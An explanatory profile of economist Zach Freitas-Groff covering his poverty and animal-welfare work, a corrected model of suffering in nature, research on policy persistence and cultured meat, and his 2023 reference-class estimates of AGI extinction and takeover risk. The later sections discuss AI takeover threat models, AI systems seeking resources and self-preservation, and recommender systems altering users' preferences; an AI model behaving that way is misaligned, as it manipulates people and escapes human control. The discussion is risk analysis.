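# Zach Freitas-Groff: Economist and AI Grantmaker

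## Early work on poverty, evidence and animal welfare, 2015 to 2019

Zach Freitas-Groff is an economist who makes grants on artificial intelligence (AI) at Longview Philanthropy, which also advises donors. Longview's staff page, *Dr. Zach Freitas-Groff*, lists a PhD in economics from Stanford and a focus on digital minds (AI systems that might be conscious or deserve moral consideration) and AI governance in the European Union. He drew notice in 2023 with an essay that estimated the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI by comparing it with past events. That October he announced that the essay had won a second prize in the AI Worldviews Contest, run by the funder Open Philanthropy.

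Four ideas recur throughout his career. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its members compare causes as different as malaria and factory farming and try to direct money to where it helps most. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, on the grounds that most of the people our choices affect may not have been born yet. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, and many longtermists consider AGI that surpasses people an existential risk.

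Freitas-Groff's earliest work was about poverty and animals. His work up to about 2019 appears under the name Zach Groff.

### Poverty research and animal activism

Groff earned a BA in Ethics, Politics and Economics at Yale, where he led Students for Proven Impact. He worked at Innovations for Poverty Action (IPA), a research organisation that studies anti-poverty programmes. An undated IPA staff page, *Zachary Groff*, lists him as a research analyst on the team of development economist Dean Karlan, after earlier work on a survey of informal moneylending. He cleaned and analysed data from several countries and helped to write policy reports and academic papers. According to his own posts, he was working at IPA in April 2016, and by September 2018 he had spent a year as a senior research analyst at Northwestern University's Global Poverty Research Lab.

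Karlan drew Groff in during his second year at college, with a lecture on randomised controlled trials that Groff happened to attend. In these trials, researchers decide by chance who receives a programme, then compare the people who got it with those who did not. Groff came away convinced that one should obviously prefer what a trial shows to work. When he told this story in *Institutional Change in Animal Rights vs. Global Poverty* (2016), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he had some reservations. He thought trials suited malaria pills but not lobbying. One or two ministers are too few to randomise, and if winning over one minister in a thousand would justify the whole effort, a trial on a few hundred will probably find nothing. Even a malaria trial can mislead, because it would not measure the harm if the pills made officials complacent and they dropped a government programme that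 did far more good.

He then drew different lessons for his two causes. He thought institutions might well be what keeps countries poor (a banker in Ghana had complained to him about people holding four IDs under four names), but outsiders have a spotty record of redesigning them, so he preferred to support education and health care, where trials offer guidance. American animal activists, by contrast, know the culture they are trying to change. Trials of one-to-one persuasion had shown little, and his reading of social scientists such as Erica Chenoweth suggested that dense, confrontational protest movements succeed. Groff saw "a pretty powerful consensus" in favour of protest, but he admitted two serious weaknesses in the evidence: historians look more at movements that won than at ones that failed, and popularity might cause protests rather than the other way round.

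*The Poor Meat Investor Problem* (2016), which he posted a month earlier under the username zdgroff, addressed a conflict between the two causes. For many poor households an animal is a form of savings, and a study by his own employer had found that giving people livestock, particularly along with other goods, could raise their incomes. Groff still thought it wrong to promote livestock. He pointed out that economists do not run experiments on whether child labour raises farm output, though it probably could, because they accept a norm that rules it out. Leaving animals outside any such norm, he argued, assumes the answer to the moral question. He also wanted the animals' interests weighed against the benefits.

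A commenter, David Moss, asked whether Groff meant only that animals' interests count equally, or that using animals is forbidden whatever the benefit. Under the first view, the benefits of using livestock might still outweigh the harms; the second is a much stronger claim. Groff replied that he would defend the prohibition by its results, since norms against violence seem to serve humans well, and that painful slaughter and the spread of industrial farming would probably outweigh the gains. He acknowledged that he might be overconfident. He wrote that he had been torn between poverty and animals a few years earlier, but was now increasingly persuaded that he should spend his time on animals.

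In *How a Former Lonely Vegan Ended up Confronting the Secretary of Agriculture* (2015), Groff described leading a protest inside a restaurant and then, at a public talk at Yale, asking the US agriculture secretary, Tom Vilsack, why he supported violence against animals. Both were actions for Direct Action Everywhere, a network best known for disruptive protests in shops. The Sentience Conference programme lists him as the network's international press coordinator. He told Splice Today, in *DxE Organizer Talks Animal Activism* (2017), that he had held one of the network's paid fellowships for part of the previous year. He had moved from Connecticut to Berkeley, where the network was concentrating its organisers, and he called a forty-year timetable for animal liberation "quite realistic".

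Groff was more guarded about the evidence on protests. In a February 2017 conversation with Animal Charity Evaluators, whose board he later joined, he described protests as a black box because most researchers agree that they can matter a great deal, but nobody is sure how. His network planned to survey activists about the diets and attitudes of their friends and families, to see whether activism spreads through social circles. According to the published summary of the conversation, the survey could not establish causation.

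### A year on how policymakers use evidence

At Northwestern, Groff spent a year studying whether people act on the results of good trials. He spent most of that time on attempts to scale up particular policies, but he also read research from medicine, education and government on how evidence gets used. He set out the findings in *What I Learned from a Year Spent Studying How to Get Policymakers to Use Evidence* (2018).

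In studies by the social scientist Carol Weiss, between 65% and 89% of policymakers reported that research influenced their work, and roughly half reported a strong influence. These figures are self-reported, and few officials would want to say that they ignore research. Findings shape officials' general view of the world over years, a process Weiss called "enlightenment", and officials seldom apply a study directly. They also use research politically, for instance to justify what they are already doing.

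Groff found that the best-supported ways to get evidence used were training and mentoring, and building evidence into an organisation's structure, for example through a research division or funding that depends on explicit evidence. Giving people evidence does little unless someone also gives them a reason to use it. He found much less support for two remedies that researchers like, collaborating with policymakers and tailoring studies to their needs. His tentative explanation was that if research works indirectly anyway, making it more direct may not help much. He found little research on how policymakers think, but some of it suggested that, like many people, they weigh losses more heavily than gains, which could make them slow to end failing programmes. His later doctoral work at Stanford examined a related question, how long policies last.

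### The 2019 paper with Yew-Kwang Ng

Groff's first notable academic result concerned wild animals. In a 1995 paper, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed "welfare biology", the study of living things and their welfare, which he defined as enjoyment minus suffering. Reducing Suffering's *Yew-Kwang Ng on Wild-Animal Suffering* quotes him ranking the paper above all his contributions to economics combined for its potential to reduce suffering. The paper also concluded that nature contains more suffering than enjoyment. Groff noticed a mistake in the proof and, as Wild Animal Initiative recounts in *Correcting a model on the balance of suffering in nature* (2019), worked with Ng to revise it. Their correction, *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019), appeared in *Biology & Philosophy* while Groff was a doctoral student.

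The original argument, in Ng's *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), treats feelings as incentives. Eating feels good and starving feels bad, and the wider the gap between the two, the harder an animal will work to eat. But producing feelings uses energy and tissue, which is why animals don't spend their lives in ecstasy or agony. Ng also assumed that each extra unit of feeling takes more of these resources than the one before, making feeling a concave function of the resources used, and that enjoyment takes about as much to produce as suffering.

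Now suppose that for every animal that survives and reproduces, *n* animals fail. Write *E* for the enjoyment of a successful animal and *S* for the suffering of a failing one, and let *C*ₑ and *C*ₛ be what each feeling costs. Natural selection, in the model, favours the largest total incentive, *E* + *S*, for a fixed bill of *C*ₑ + *nC*ₛ. Suffering appears *n* times in the bill because *n* animals go through it. At the optimum,

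*n* × *E*′(*C*ₑ) = *S*′(*C*ₛ),

where the prime marks the extra feeling that a little more spending buys. In words, when failure is common, suffering has to deliver more feeling per unit of cost to be worth its price. With flattening curves that happens only at low levels of spending, so each failing animal suffers less than each successful one enjoys. Ng called this a kind of God-made fairness. Groff's 2019 talk on the paper puts it concretely: if 50 of every 100 offspring die young in one species and 99 of every 100 in another, the model implies that each of the 99 suffers less than each of the 50.

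So there are more sufferers, but each suffers less, and total suffering depends on which effect is larger. Ng inferred from a drawing of the curves that total suffering, *nS*, must exceed *E*, and called this result the Buddhist Premise, but the inference fails.

One example is enough to show this. Suppose the feeling produced equals the cost raised to the power 3/4, a curve that flattens as Ng required, and two animals fail for each one that succeeds. At a cost of 1 unit, each failing animal suffers 1 unit. The optimal cost for the successful animal is then 16 units, because *n* = 2 requires the curve to be half as steep there as it is at 1. Sixteen to the power 3/4 is 8, so enjoyment exceeds suffering by 8 units to 2, the opposite of what Ng had concluded.

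The answer depends on how sharply the curve bends. With a square root in place of the 3/4 power, enjoyment and suffering are equal, and with a curve that bends more sharply, such as a cube root, suffering is greater. For the general case, Groff and Ng showed that suffering exceeds enjoyment if the *square* of the function is concave, not just the function itself. There is some reason to expect the function itself to be concave, since animals get used to repeated stimuli and people get less from each extra dollar. Hardly anyone has an intuition about whether its square should be concave too, and Groff and Ng knew of no biological evidence on this.

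They also tried a logarithmic curve, drawing on research in the psychology of perception, which finds that people notice proportional changes in a stimulus, and on surveys in which life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. Either enjoyment or suffering could still be greater. With the formula's scaling constant set to 1 and two failures per success, an average budget of 1 unit per animal gives about 1.10 for enjoyment and 0.81 for suffering. With a budget of 3 units, suffering is greater, at 2.20 compared with 1.79 for enjoyment. On one reading, a larger budget represents more intense experience, so animals with richer inner lives may have the worse balance, but Groff warned his audience not to make much of that reading.

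### How much the correction changes

Groff and Ng claimed that evolutionary theory alone does not show whether enjoyment or suffering predominates in nature, and that writers on wild animals should therefore become somewhat less pessimistic. They did not claim that enjoyment predominates. In the meantime, they recommended research and conventional views on conservation. In a note on his blog post, *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?* (2019), Groff warned that both the 1995 model and the new one are probably deeply flawed. When asked after his talk for his best guess, he said that he was uncertain, and that the result was mainly a reason to pause before any radical action based on the idea that suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature.

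How much the correction should change someone's view depends on how much they had relied on the 1995 proof. Groff suspected that many people had relied on it without knowing, because they cited papers that cited Ng. Brian Tomasik, an influential writer on wild-animal suffering, replied under the forum version of the post that he had never considered the proof more than an extremely weak argument. He trusted observation of actual animals more, and he believed that no amount of pleasure in some animals can outweigh unbearable suffering in others. Groff agreed that such arguments deserve little weight. Judging by that exchange, the correction's practical effect is probably modest, at least for people whose pessimism came from thinking about thousands of hatchlings that die within days. Groff himself said in the talk that the correction does not directly challenge that intuition.

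Magnus Vinding, who also writes on the ethics of suffering, raised a different objection on the blog. He thought "suffering predominates" could mean that there is more suffering, that it matters more, or that people have stronger duties about it, and that the paper conflated these meanings. Groff answered that he and Ng meant only the descriptive claim about quantity. That claim still requires measuring suffering and enjoyment on one scale, which Vinding also doubted was possible.

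The argument's biological assumptions are less secure than its mathematics. Mal Graham of Wild Animal Initiative, who responded to the talk, objected that evolution rarely optimises a single trait, because animals inherit the body plans of their ancestors. The human spine, for example, is not what anyone would design for an upright animal. Groff accepted the point. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, an essay from February 2026, takes the objection much further. It is aimed mainly at readers who had begun to reason that frequent suffering must be mild, and less at Groff, who had disclaimed strong conclusions.

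Mayflies fit that reasoning fairly well, since an adult lives a day or two and has little use for pain that teaches it to protect its legs. Sea turtles are a counterexample. Most hatchlings die, but the survivors may need their limbs for fifty years or more, so a turtle benefits from a working pain system from the start, and there is no reason to expect that system to shut off while a bird eats the hatchling. Hunger and fear are also a problem for the argument, since an animal that stopped feeling hungry because it was always hungry would stop looking for food. Some suffering, like arthritis in old age or the effects of internal parasites, serves no purpose that selection could have shaped.

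The 1995 proof still fails despite these points, because a counterexample to a theorem holds even if the model behind it is unrealistic. But they do weaken the inference from the model to real animals, which Groff and Ng made in one place. They wrote that observation "confirms" the trade-off between the number of sufferers and the severity of their suffering, because animals with huge broods tend to live short lives. A short life limits how long a hatchling can suffer, but it is poor evidence about how painful dying is.

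## Stanford and the study of how long policies last, to 2025

Groff's fields at Stanford were public economics, political economy and behavioural economics. He had support from the US National Science Foundation, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research and the Forethought Foundation, which funded academic work on how to do the most good. By 2023 he was publishing as Zach Freitas-Groff.

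His main project at Stanford was about how long a law will matter, which anyone who campaigns for one has to guess. A campaign achieves less than it seems to if legislators repeal the law in a few years or would have passed it soon anyway. Effective altruists who compare charities tend to guess low. One report assumed that every ballot initiative brought its policy forward by four years. Another estimate credited the Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, with bringing US regulation of coal plants forward by 18 months.

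On 2 November 2023 Freitas-Groff announced his job market paper, the research that new economists circulate when they apply for academic posts. He noted that Oregon had an income tax and neighbouring Washington did not, seemingly because of choices made nearly a century earlier, and he wanted to know whether such persistence was typical. Five days later the economist Tyler Cowen posted the abstract on the blog Marginal Revolution, in *Persistence in policy* (2023). Freitas-Groff also wrote a longer account for effective altruists, *How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023).

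### Learning from close votes

Policy persistence is the effect of passing a policy now on whether it is in force decades later. Simply comparing policies that passed with policies that failed would mix up this effect with the effect of popularity, because popular policies pass more often and also last longer.

Close votes avoid this problem. Suppose 50.4% of voters in one state approve a ban on some farming practice, and 49.6% approve the same ban in another state. Opinion in the two states is practically identical, and the weather on polling day might have decided whether each ban passed. If the first state still has its ban forty years later and the second never adopted one, the vote itself is probably the reason. One pair of states could differ by chance, but chance differences should average out over hundreds of votes. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. They look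 for a jump in some later outcome at a cutoff, and they can attribute the jump to crossing the cutoff as long as nobody can steer results to just above it.

Freitas-Groff built a dataset of more than 800 state policies that US voters decided in close referendums since 1900. For the main comparison, he took votes within 2.5 percentage points of the passage threshold, usually 50%, and traced whether each policy, or some version of it, was in force in later years.

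He found that passing a referendum makes a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 and even 100 years later. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed are in place, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Supporters of a failed measure often try again and win within a few years or decades, but after that the gap between the two groups hardly narrows.

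He estimated that the effect of passing a policy halves in about 50 years. At that rate, 25 points would be left after a century, but he found about 40, so the decay slows down. From this he concluded that passing gives a policy, on average, at least 100 extra years in force.

That last figure goes beyond the data. If the effect starts at 100 points, falls to 50 after fifty years and to 40 after a hundred, it adds up to at most about 60 extra years in the first century. The other 40 or more depend on the effect lasting well into a second century, but the oldest votes in the dataset date from 1900.

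### Why policies last

Freitas-Groff scored each policy's impact on a five-point scale and also looked at official forecasts of what it would do to public finances. Neither measure predicted how persistent the policy was, which suggests that the results don't just reflect trivial laws that nobody bothers to repeal. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, because legislators often repeal such laws. The pattern was similar across topics and the political spectrum.

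He also checked other ways of making policy, using new data on Congress and foreign referendums and existing data on state legislation. The samples for legislation and foreign referendums are much smaller and cover a shorter period, but the pattern is similar. The main exception is policies that leave room for bargaining. Bills that fail in Congress often pass later in a weaker form, and he saw something similar with taxes, where the losing side can settle for a small change in the rate.

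His explanation is that people stop paying attention. A measure tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest later returns to normal, so hardly anyone pushes to repeal the measure if it passed or revive it if it failed. He found no evidence that voters change their minds once a policy is in force, or that policies build their own support over time. Persistence was lower where a policy directly affected more people or had drawn more news coverage before the election season, which fits his explanation because people keep thinking about those issues.

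If he is right, many laws are in force, or not, for reasons that have little to do with what voters want today. In replies to readers, he said that the people who propose policies are "very much in the driver's seat". He thought this supported the effective altruist habit of looking for neglected issues. One reader was puzzled, because an issue with its own referendum did not seem neglected. Freitas-Groff answered that what matters is how much attention an issue gets when it is not on the ballot.

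### Doubts about popular policies and long horizons

Another reader asked whether the result holds for policies that win easily, since close votes involve policies with middling support. A popular measure that failed would presumably pass before long, so passing it now would change less.

Freitas-Groff had two kinds of evidence on whether his findings apply to more popular measures. The first came from states that require a supermajority, where a measure can get well over half the vote and still be close to the threshold. Results there looked broadly similar. Failed measures were perhaps more likely to pass later, especially in the first decade, but the estimates were noisy, and a supermajority rule also makes repeal harder. The second was a simulation that held voters' support fixed and chose at random which policies passed. For initiatives with support above 55%, persistence was about 25%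 smaller at 100 years, which would reduce the main result from an effect of 40 points to about 30. This discount is modest, but it comes from a model of how voters and campaigners behave, not from a record of what happened to popular measures.

He also pointed out that passing a measure already on the ballot differs from getting it there. Backers of a narrowly defeated measure often try again, and their later wins shrink the measured effect of the first vote. A donor deciding whether to fund a campaign at all should not assume those later attempts would have happened anyway, at least if nobody else would pay for them. He estimated the long-run effect of a successful campaign at around 60 points, using a method from earlier research and the fairly strong assumption that passage has the same effect on the first attempt as on any later one.

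Freitas-Groff wrote that effective altruists usually assumed a policy would last about five years when estimating its value, and that this was too low by more than a factor of ten. A commenter replied that analysts may choose a short period on purpose, because benefits can fade while the law stays in force. Freitas-Groff agreed that the two durations are linked and said he could see using 50 to 100 years instead of the 150 his results seemed to suggest, but he still thought five or ten was far too low. The commenter then asked why halving the figure was enough and suggested studying outcomes directly, such as the number of hens in cages.

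The most important gap in the evidence seems to be that the data cover whether a policy is in force, not whether it still has an effect. A law can stay in force for a century while farmers ignore it or technology makes it irrelevant. Freitas-Groff acknowledged that technology could do this, and gave the arrival of transformative AI as an example. He also found little sign that campaigners who lose on one policy make up for it with a loosely related one, but he was still unsure about this. As one reader noted, the finding about persistence also means that bad policies would last just as long as good ones. Freitas-Groff later gave the persistence of early choices as a reason to work on digital minds.

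### Cultured meat and attitudes to farming

Freitas-Groff kept up his interest in animals. In 2022, while he was a student at Stanford, the university held a conference session on the economics of animal welfare. Many animal advocates had hoped that people would find it easier to admit that factory farming is wrong if they could replace farmed meat with cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells without slaughter. One of his own experiments examines this question.

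*The Impact of New Products on Ethical Beliefs* (Freitas-Groff, Macdonald and Vivalt, 2024) uses a model of motivated beliefs, in which people shade their beliefs to avoid feeling bad. A person's guilt is *ωxc*, where *c* is the amount of meat they eat, *x* is how much harm they believe farming does, and *ω* is how prone they are to guilt. If *x* rises by a small amount *ε*, guilt rises by *ωcε*, so people who eat more meat have more reason to believe that farming does little harm. A good substitute for meat lowers *c*, which weakens this motive and should raise concern for animals. A substitute that nobody wants should have no effect.

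They tested this on 6,000 US residents, a nationally representative sample from the polling firm YouGov. Everyone read a short passage about the growth of meat consumption and its harms, and then a description of a meatball. The meatball was cultured for 80% of the sample, plant-based for 10% and conventional for 10%. Half of the cultured meat group also read comments from earlier participants who called the product "disgusting" and "unnatural". Some read an article defending cultured meat, which had no effect.

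Nearly all the participants then watched a 90-second undercover video from a pig farm that supplies Walmart. Afterwards they answered questions about the ethics of meat, chose between vouchers for conventional and plant-based meat, and decided how much of a possible $20 bonus to give to a charity for farm animals. The researchers carried out the choices of a random subset of participants, so people had a reason to choose honestly.

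Reading about cultured meat, rather than a conventional meatball, made people agree less that eating vegetarian food is morally preferable, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They also valued conventional meat about 10% more relative to plant-based meat, although that result is only weakly significant. Donations did not change detectably, and reading about a plant-based meatball had no clear effect on any of these measures.

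Freitas-Groff and colleagues suspected a backlash. Nearly 40% of the people who read about cultured meat were "not interested at all" in it, yet most said they would eat it, so they may have expected it to replace the meat they like, rather than be sold alongside it. Plant-based meat has been sold for years without replacing beef, which might be why it provoked no such reaction. Alternatively, people may have expected cultured meat to replace vegetarian options, so that they would eat more meat and want to feel better about it. But that would not obviously explain why they came to prefer conventional meat to plant-based meat.

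The working paper also has a more hopeful finding, that people led to see cultured meat more favourably care more about animals, but the evidence for it is mixed. The researchers showed the hostile comments to a random half of the cultured meat group, which made them like the product less, and used the difference between the halves to estimate the effect of liking it. On this estimate, people who like cultured meat more believe farming does more harm to animals, expect to cut their meat consumption further, and value conventional meat less. But on whether vegetarian food is morally preferable, the question that produced the headline result, the two halves differed by only 0.04 points, indistinguishable from zero.

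The method also assumes that the comments affect people only through their opinion of cultured meat. That is doubtful, since seeing strangers sneer at a meat alternative could also make people more comfortable eating ordinary meat.

The backlash itself has better support. Two further experiments, with 5,175 online workers in total, gave qualitatively similar results. The YouGov survey had used the industry's term "clean meat", which could sound like an insult to ordinary meat, but one of the further experiments found that using "cultured meat" instead made little difference. According to the Sentience Institute, which studies social change for animals, Macdonald and Vivalt had already found slightly negative effects in 2017. More independent support comes from Harris (2020), who found in *The Effects of Animal-Free Food Technology Awareness on Animal Farming Opposition* that information about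 new animal-free foods significantly lowered opposition to animal farming. All these experiments measure how people react to reading about a product, and attitudes could change once people can buy it and find they like it.

By the time the working paper appeared, Freitas-Groff listed his affiliations as Longview Philanthropy and the Population Wellbeing Initiative at the University of Texas at Austin.

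### Giving to people who can give back

In April 2025 he announced another working paper, written with Oliver Hauser, Johannes Lohse and a third co-author. People today have little selfish reason to pay for benefits that arrive after they die. Some economists have proposed a solution for generations whose lives overlap. If the young support the old only when the old have invested in them, the old benefit from investing. Social pensions might work a bit like this. The working paper tests the idea on chains of strangers.

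A design in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists publicly record their plans for experiments, closely matches this one and is very likely the same study. Participants would be recruited online in the UK and randomly assigned places in a chain, without knowing their own place. Each would receive 20 points, worth 80 pence, and could keep them, pass them back to the previous person or pass them forward to the next. Points passed back would be tripled and points passed forward would be multiplied by five, but there was a 20% chance that the chain would end before the next person.

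A selfish player would give forward only in the hope of a reward. The giver loses one point for each point given and receives three for each point the next person sends back, but there is only an 80% chance that a next person exists. Giving therefore benefits the giver only if each point given leads the next person to send back more than about 0.42 points. One planned variation was to tell some players what earlier players had done, so that they could reward generosity. Another was to send the forward gift to the person two places down the chain, so that the next person, the only one who could reward the giver, got nothing from it.

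In the second variation, the gift goes to a person two places ahead, who exists with a probability of only 64% (0.8 × 0.8), so people might give less because the gift is less likely to arrive. If giving did fall, the researchers planned a follow-up in which the gift still went to the next person but had the same 64% chance of arriving. Any remaining difference would then be due to the broken link between giving and getting back.

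According to Hauser's *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the experiment gave only limited evidence that self-interest can sustain cooperation. Overlapping generations did help, but through a mixture of altruism, some expectation of getting something back, and other kinds of concern for others. This is fairly good news for anyone who hopes that people will look after their immediate successors, though each player risked less than a pound. It offers less to longtermists because, as Hauser points out, anyone who does a favour for people in the far future will be long dead before they can return it.

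## The 2023 essay on the risk of AGI catastrophe

While still studying economics at Stanford, Freitas-Groff asked for evidence behind claims about AI. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued in *Human Compatible* that social media algorithms change what people want, because predictable users click more reliably. In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, Freitas-Groff (2021) agreed that a sophisticated enough system would do this, but doubted that it was happening yet. Because people are hard to change, he expected systems to gain much less from changing preferences than from showing people what they already like. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed to a Facebook experiment with notifications, in which software learned by trial and error. The experiment suggested a possible incentive to change preferences, but it didn't show that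 anyone's preferences had changed.

Two years later, Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might influence its views on AI. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) set two questions. One was how likely humanity is to suffer an existential catastrophe through losing control of an AGI system, assuming someone develops AGI by 2070. Under the contest rules (Open Philanthropy, 2023), entries had to be first published between 23 September 2022 and 31 May 2023, and two thirds of the judging depended on whether an essay changed a judge's beliefs.

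Freitas-Groff's entry, *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, cites a report from April 2023, so he must have finished it in the last weeks before the deadline. He wrote that the document was rougher than he would normally share, but that he was releasing it because of "the conversation happening now about AI risks and timelines". The contest probably influenced him too, judging by his headline estimates, which run to 2070. Nothing on record connects the essay to his 2021 question, except that he wanted evidence in both cases.

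### Why start from comparable cases

A reference class is a set of past or comparable events whose frequency serves as a starting estimate of how likely a new event is. An insurer who knows only a new driver's age can start from the accident rate of drivers that age. This estimate is a prior, a probability held before weighing the evidence and arguments specific to the case.

Freitas-Groff suggested updating a prior by thinking about the odds that each argument implies. If the prior for a catastrophe is 4%, or odds of 1 to 24, an argument strong enough to multiply the odds by ten makes them 10 to 24, a probability of about 29%. The result depends heavily on the prior, since the same argument raises a prior of 0.03% to only about 0.3%.

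His main reason for working this way came from research on forecasting. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that estimates based on similar past cases are much more likely to be realistic than estimates based on the details of the case at hand. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner observed that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and adjust it. Freitas-Groff added that most people are bad at judging probabilities close to zero. He also thought that theories about AGI have implications that can be tested against history. If almost any intelligent agent will seek resources and try to preserve itself, as many writers on AI risk argue, intelligent animals should do so too.

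Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had complained that people use reference classes to end conversations, and Freitas-Groff replied that they should be used to start them. Another common complaint is that the method turns into "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps offering its favourite comparison and the debate makes no progress. He found this objection informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of results gives some indication of what range is reasonable, and everyone can at least see which comparison a very high or very low estimate relies on.

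Another critique, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argues that AI extinction risk has no reference class, whereas insurers can estimate a driver's risk from data on similar drivers. Freitas-Groff agreed that superhuman AGI is "in a real sense unprecedented", but thought it fitted loosely into several classes. His reply to the tennis objection is a better defence of the range of estimates than of any average of them. Insurers find out each year whether they chose the right comparison, but nobody can find that out for human extinction.

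Even when there are plenty of past events to count, the estimated rate of catastrophes depends on how a catastrophe is defined. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* found that events killing at least 1% of the world's population within a decade have occurred at a rate of about 2% per year since 1500. The rate for events killing 10% is 0.2%.

### The six classes

Freitas-Groff estimated the probability that superhuman AI causes human extinction and the share of the resources otherwise available to humans that such AI comes to control, which he called takeover. Takeover is broader than existential risk because it could be good or bad, while extinction is narrower because it excludes futures in which people survive but permanently lose power.

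The table gives his fifty-year estimates. The first figure in each pair is a weighted arithmetic mean, and the second is a weighted geometric mean.

| Reference class | Extinction | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | 6.7% / 0.52% | 6.0% / 0.014% |
| Other alleged threats to human survival | 0.0054% / 0.00037% | not estimated |
| Past inventions | 3.9% / 2.8% | 14% / 9.2% |
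| AI systems to date | 0.072% / 0.14% | 31% / 56% |
| Governments and corporations | not estimated | 20% / 29% |
| Product defects | 2.3% / 0.065% | not estimated |
| All classes, weighted | 3.8% / 0.032% | 16% / 26% |

Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the comparison with species, then to the comparison with other alleged threats, and far less to the rest. People already make the species comparison informally, for instance when they point out that the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. One objection is that humans wiped out animals through hunting and disease, which may have little to do with AGI. He answered that these are ways a species expands without regard for its neighbours.

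The class of other threats includes asteroids, exploding stars and biological attacks. It is useful if you think killing every human is difficult whatever the cause. He expected these figures to be too low for AGI because, unlike an asteroid, it could pursue goals.

For inventions, he counted past technologies that might have looked threatening when they were new. None has ended humanity, but a handful of safe inventions does not prove that the risk is zero. He used a standard statistical starting point, the Jeffreys prior, which in effect adds half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After *n* threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next one is

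0.5 / (*n* + 1) = 1 / (2*n* + 2).

His fifty-year figures imply about 7 inventions on one definition, which gives a risk of 6.3%, and about 81 on another, which gives 0.6%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on which inventions look threatening to the person counting. More careful counting also would not solve the problem that if one of these inventions had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it.

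Some of the other measures are odder. For governments and corporations, he included the 99.9% of people who are citizens of some state and US government spending as a share of the economy, 44%. Citizenship doesn't give a government control of everything a person owns, and he admitted that it is difficult to separate what belongs to an organisation from what belongs to its members. For product defects, the figures range from the 58.5% of car models that face a recall within fifty years to a chance of about 1 in 5 billion that contaminated or otherwise defective meat kills someone.

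### From mammoths to a percentage

For the species class, he based his starting estimate on the extinction of megafauna, large animals such as mammoths. About half of the world's megafauna species died out shortly after humans arrived. If AGI would affect people as people affected megafauna, the starting estimate for human extinction is 50%.

But humans are one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knew, none of the others had driven another species extinct. Averaging over all eight gives 50% / 8 = 6.25%, and averaging over the approximately 450 species of primate gives 50% / 450, or about 0.11%. He kept all three figures and also worked with genera, the next level up in biological classification. After humans arrived, 67% of megafauna genera were lost, and dividing that by the four genera of great apes gives about 17%.

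The choice to divide by eight matters more here than the fossil record. It guards against picking the most dramatic case in hindsight. But the essay defines AGI as more intelligent than people, so gorillas seem to provide little evidence about it. Freitas-Groff acknowledged that the exception is probably also the most intelligent species, which could mean that AGI threatens humans more than humans threatened other animals.

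He also had to convert thousands of years of human history into a few decades of AI. If AGI moves at the pace of a biological species, it would do almost nothing in fifty years, so under that assumption he set the human-based figures to zero. If the amount of computation matters instead, AGI could get through the equivalent of human history in that time, so he left the figures unchanged. He gave the two assumptions equal weight.

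In the Americas and Australia, where humans appeared abruptly, 62% to 80% of megafauna died out, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff saw this pattern as a historical analogy for worries about a fast takeoff, in which AI becomes superhuman before people have time to adapt.

### The headline figures and the two averages

Freitas-Groff put the prior for human extinction caused by AGI by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with means of about 0.03% to 4%. His prior for AGI control of human resources ranged from 5% to 60%, with means of about 16% to 26%. He did not show how he arrived at the ends of either range. He thought existential risk should lie between the risk of extinction and the risk of AGI control.

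He concluded that concern about AGI is not a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands a sacrifice to avert an enormous but absurdly unlikely disaster. He also concluded that most of the classes do not support a better-than-even chance of extinction, and that arguing for one requires relying very heavily on what humans did to megafauna. He was most surprised by how much larger the risk of takeover looked than the risk of extinction.

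The two means for extinction differ by a factor of more than 100 because small estimates affect them differently. If one comparison gives a risk of 10% and another gives 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it would hardly change if the second estimate were a thousand times smaller. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the two estimates multiplied together, is 0.1%, and a tiny estimate lowers it as strongly as a large one raises it. Freitas-Groff took the geometric mean of the odds, *p* / (1 − *p*), instead of the probabilities *p*, which makes little difference when the probabilities are small. He replaced zeros with the next smallest value because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero.

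The better average depends on why the estimates disagree. If they are noisy measurements of the same thing, there is a good case for the geometric mean. If one comparison is right and nobody knows which, the arithmetic mean is better, because a one-in-ten chance that the true risk is 40% makes the overall risk at least 4%. Reference classes for AGI look more like the second case, since they are rival ideas about what AGI resembles. That favours the 4% end of the range, although Freitas-Groff reported both.

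### Checking the numbers

He chose the weights by judgment and invited readers to copy his spreadsheet and try their own. He admitted playing "a bit fast and loose" with the exact model, and the dates are one example of this. The tables generally cover the fifty years after superhuman AI arrives, but the headline gives the risk by 2070. The two periods would roughly match only if superhuman AI had arrived by about 2020.

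Some of the printed averages cannot be right. For AI's share of the economy after fifty years, the printed arithmetic mean is 30.5%, which is below the printed minimum of 34.3%. Freitas-Groff gave no explanation. The minimum is also wrong, because the seven estimates in the full document range from 52.2% to 69.3%. The mean is half the average of the first two estimates, 69.3% and 52.8%, which suggests that his weights added up to a half instead of one. Correcting this would raise the overall takeover mean of 16%.

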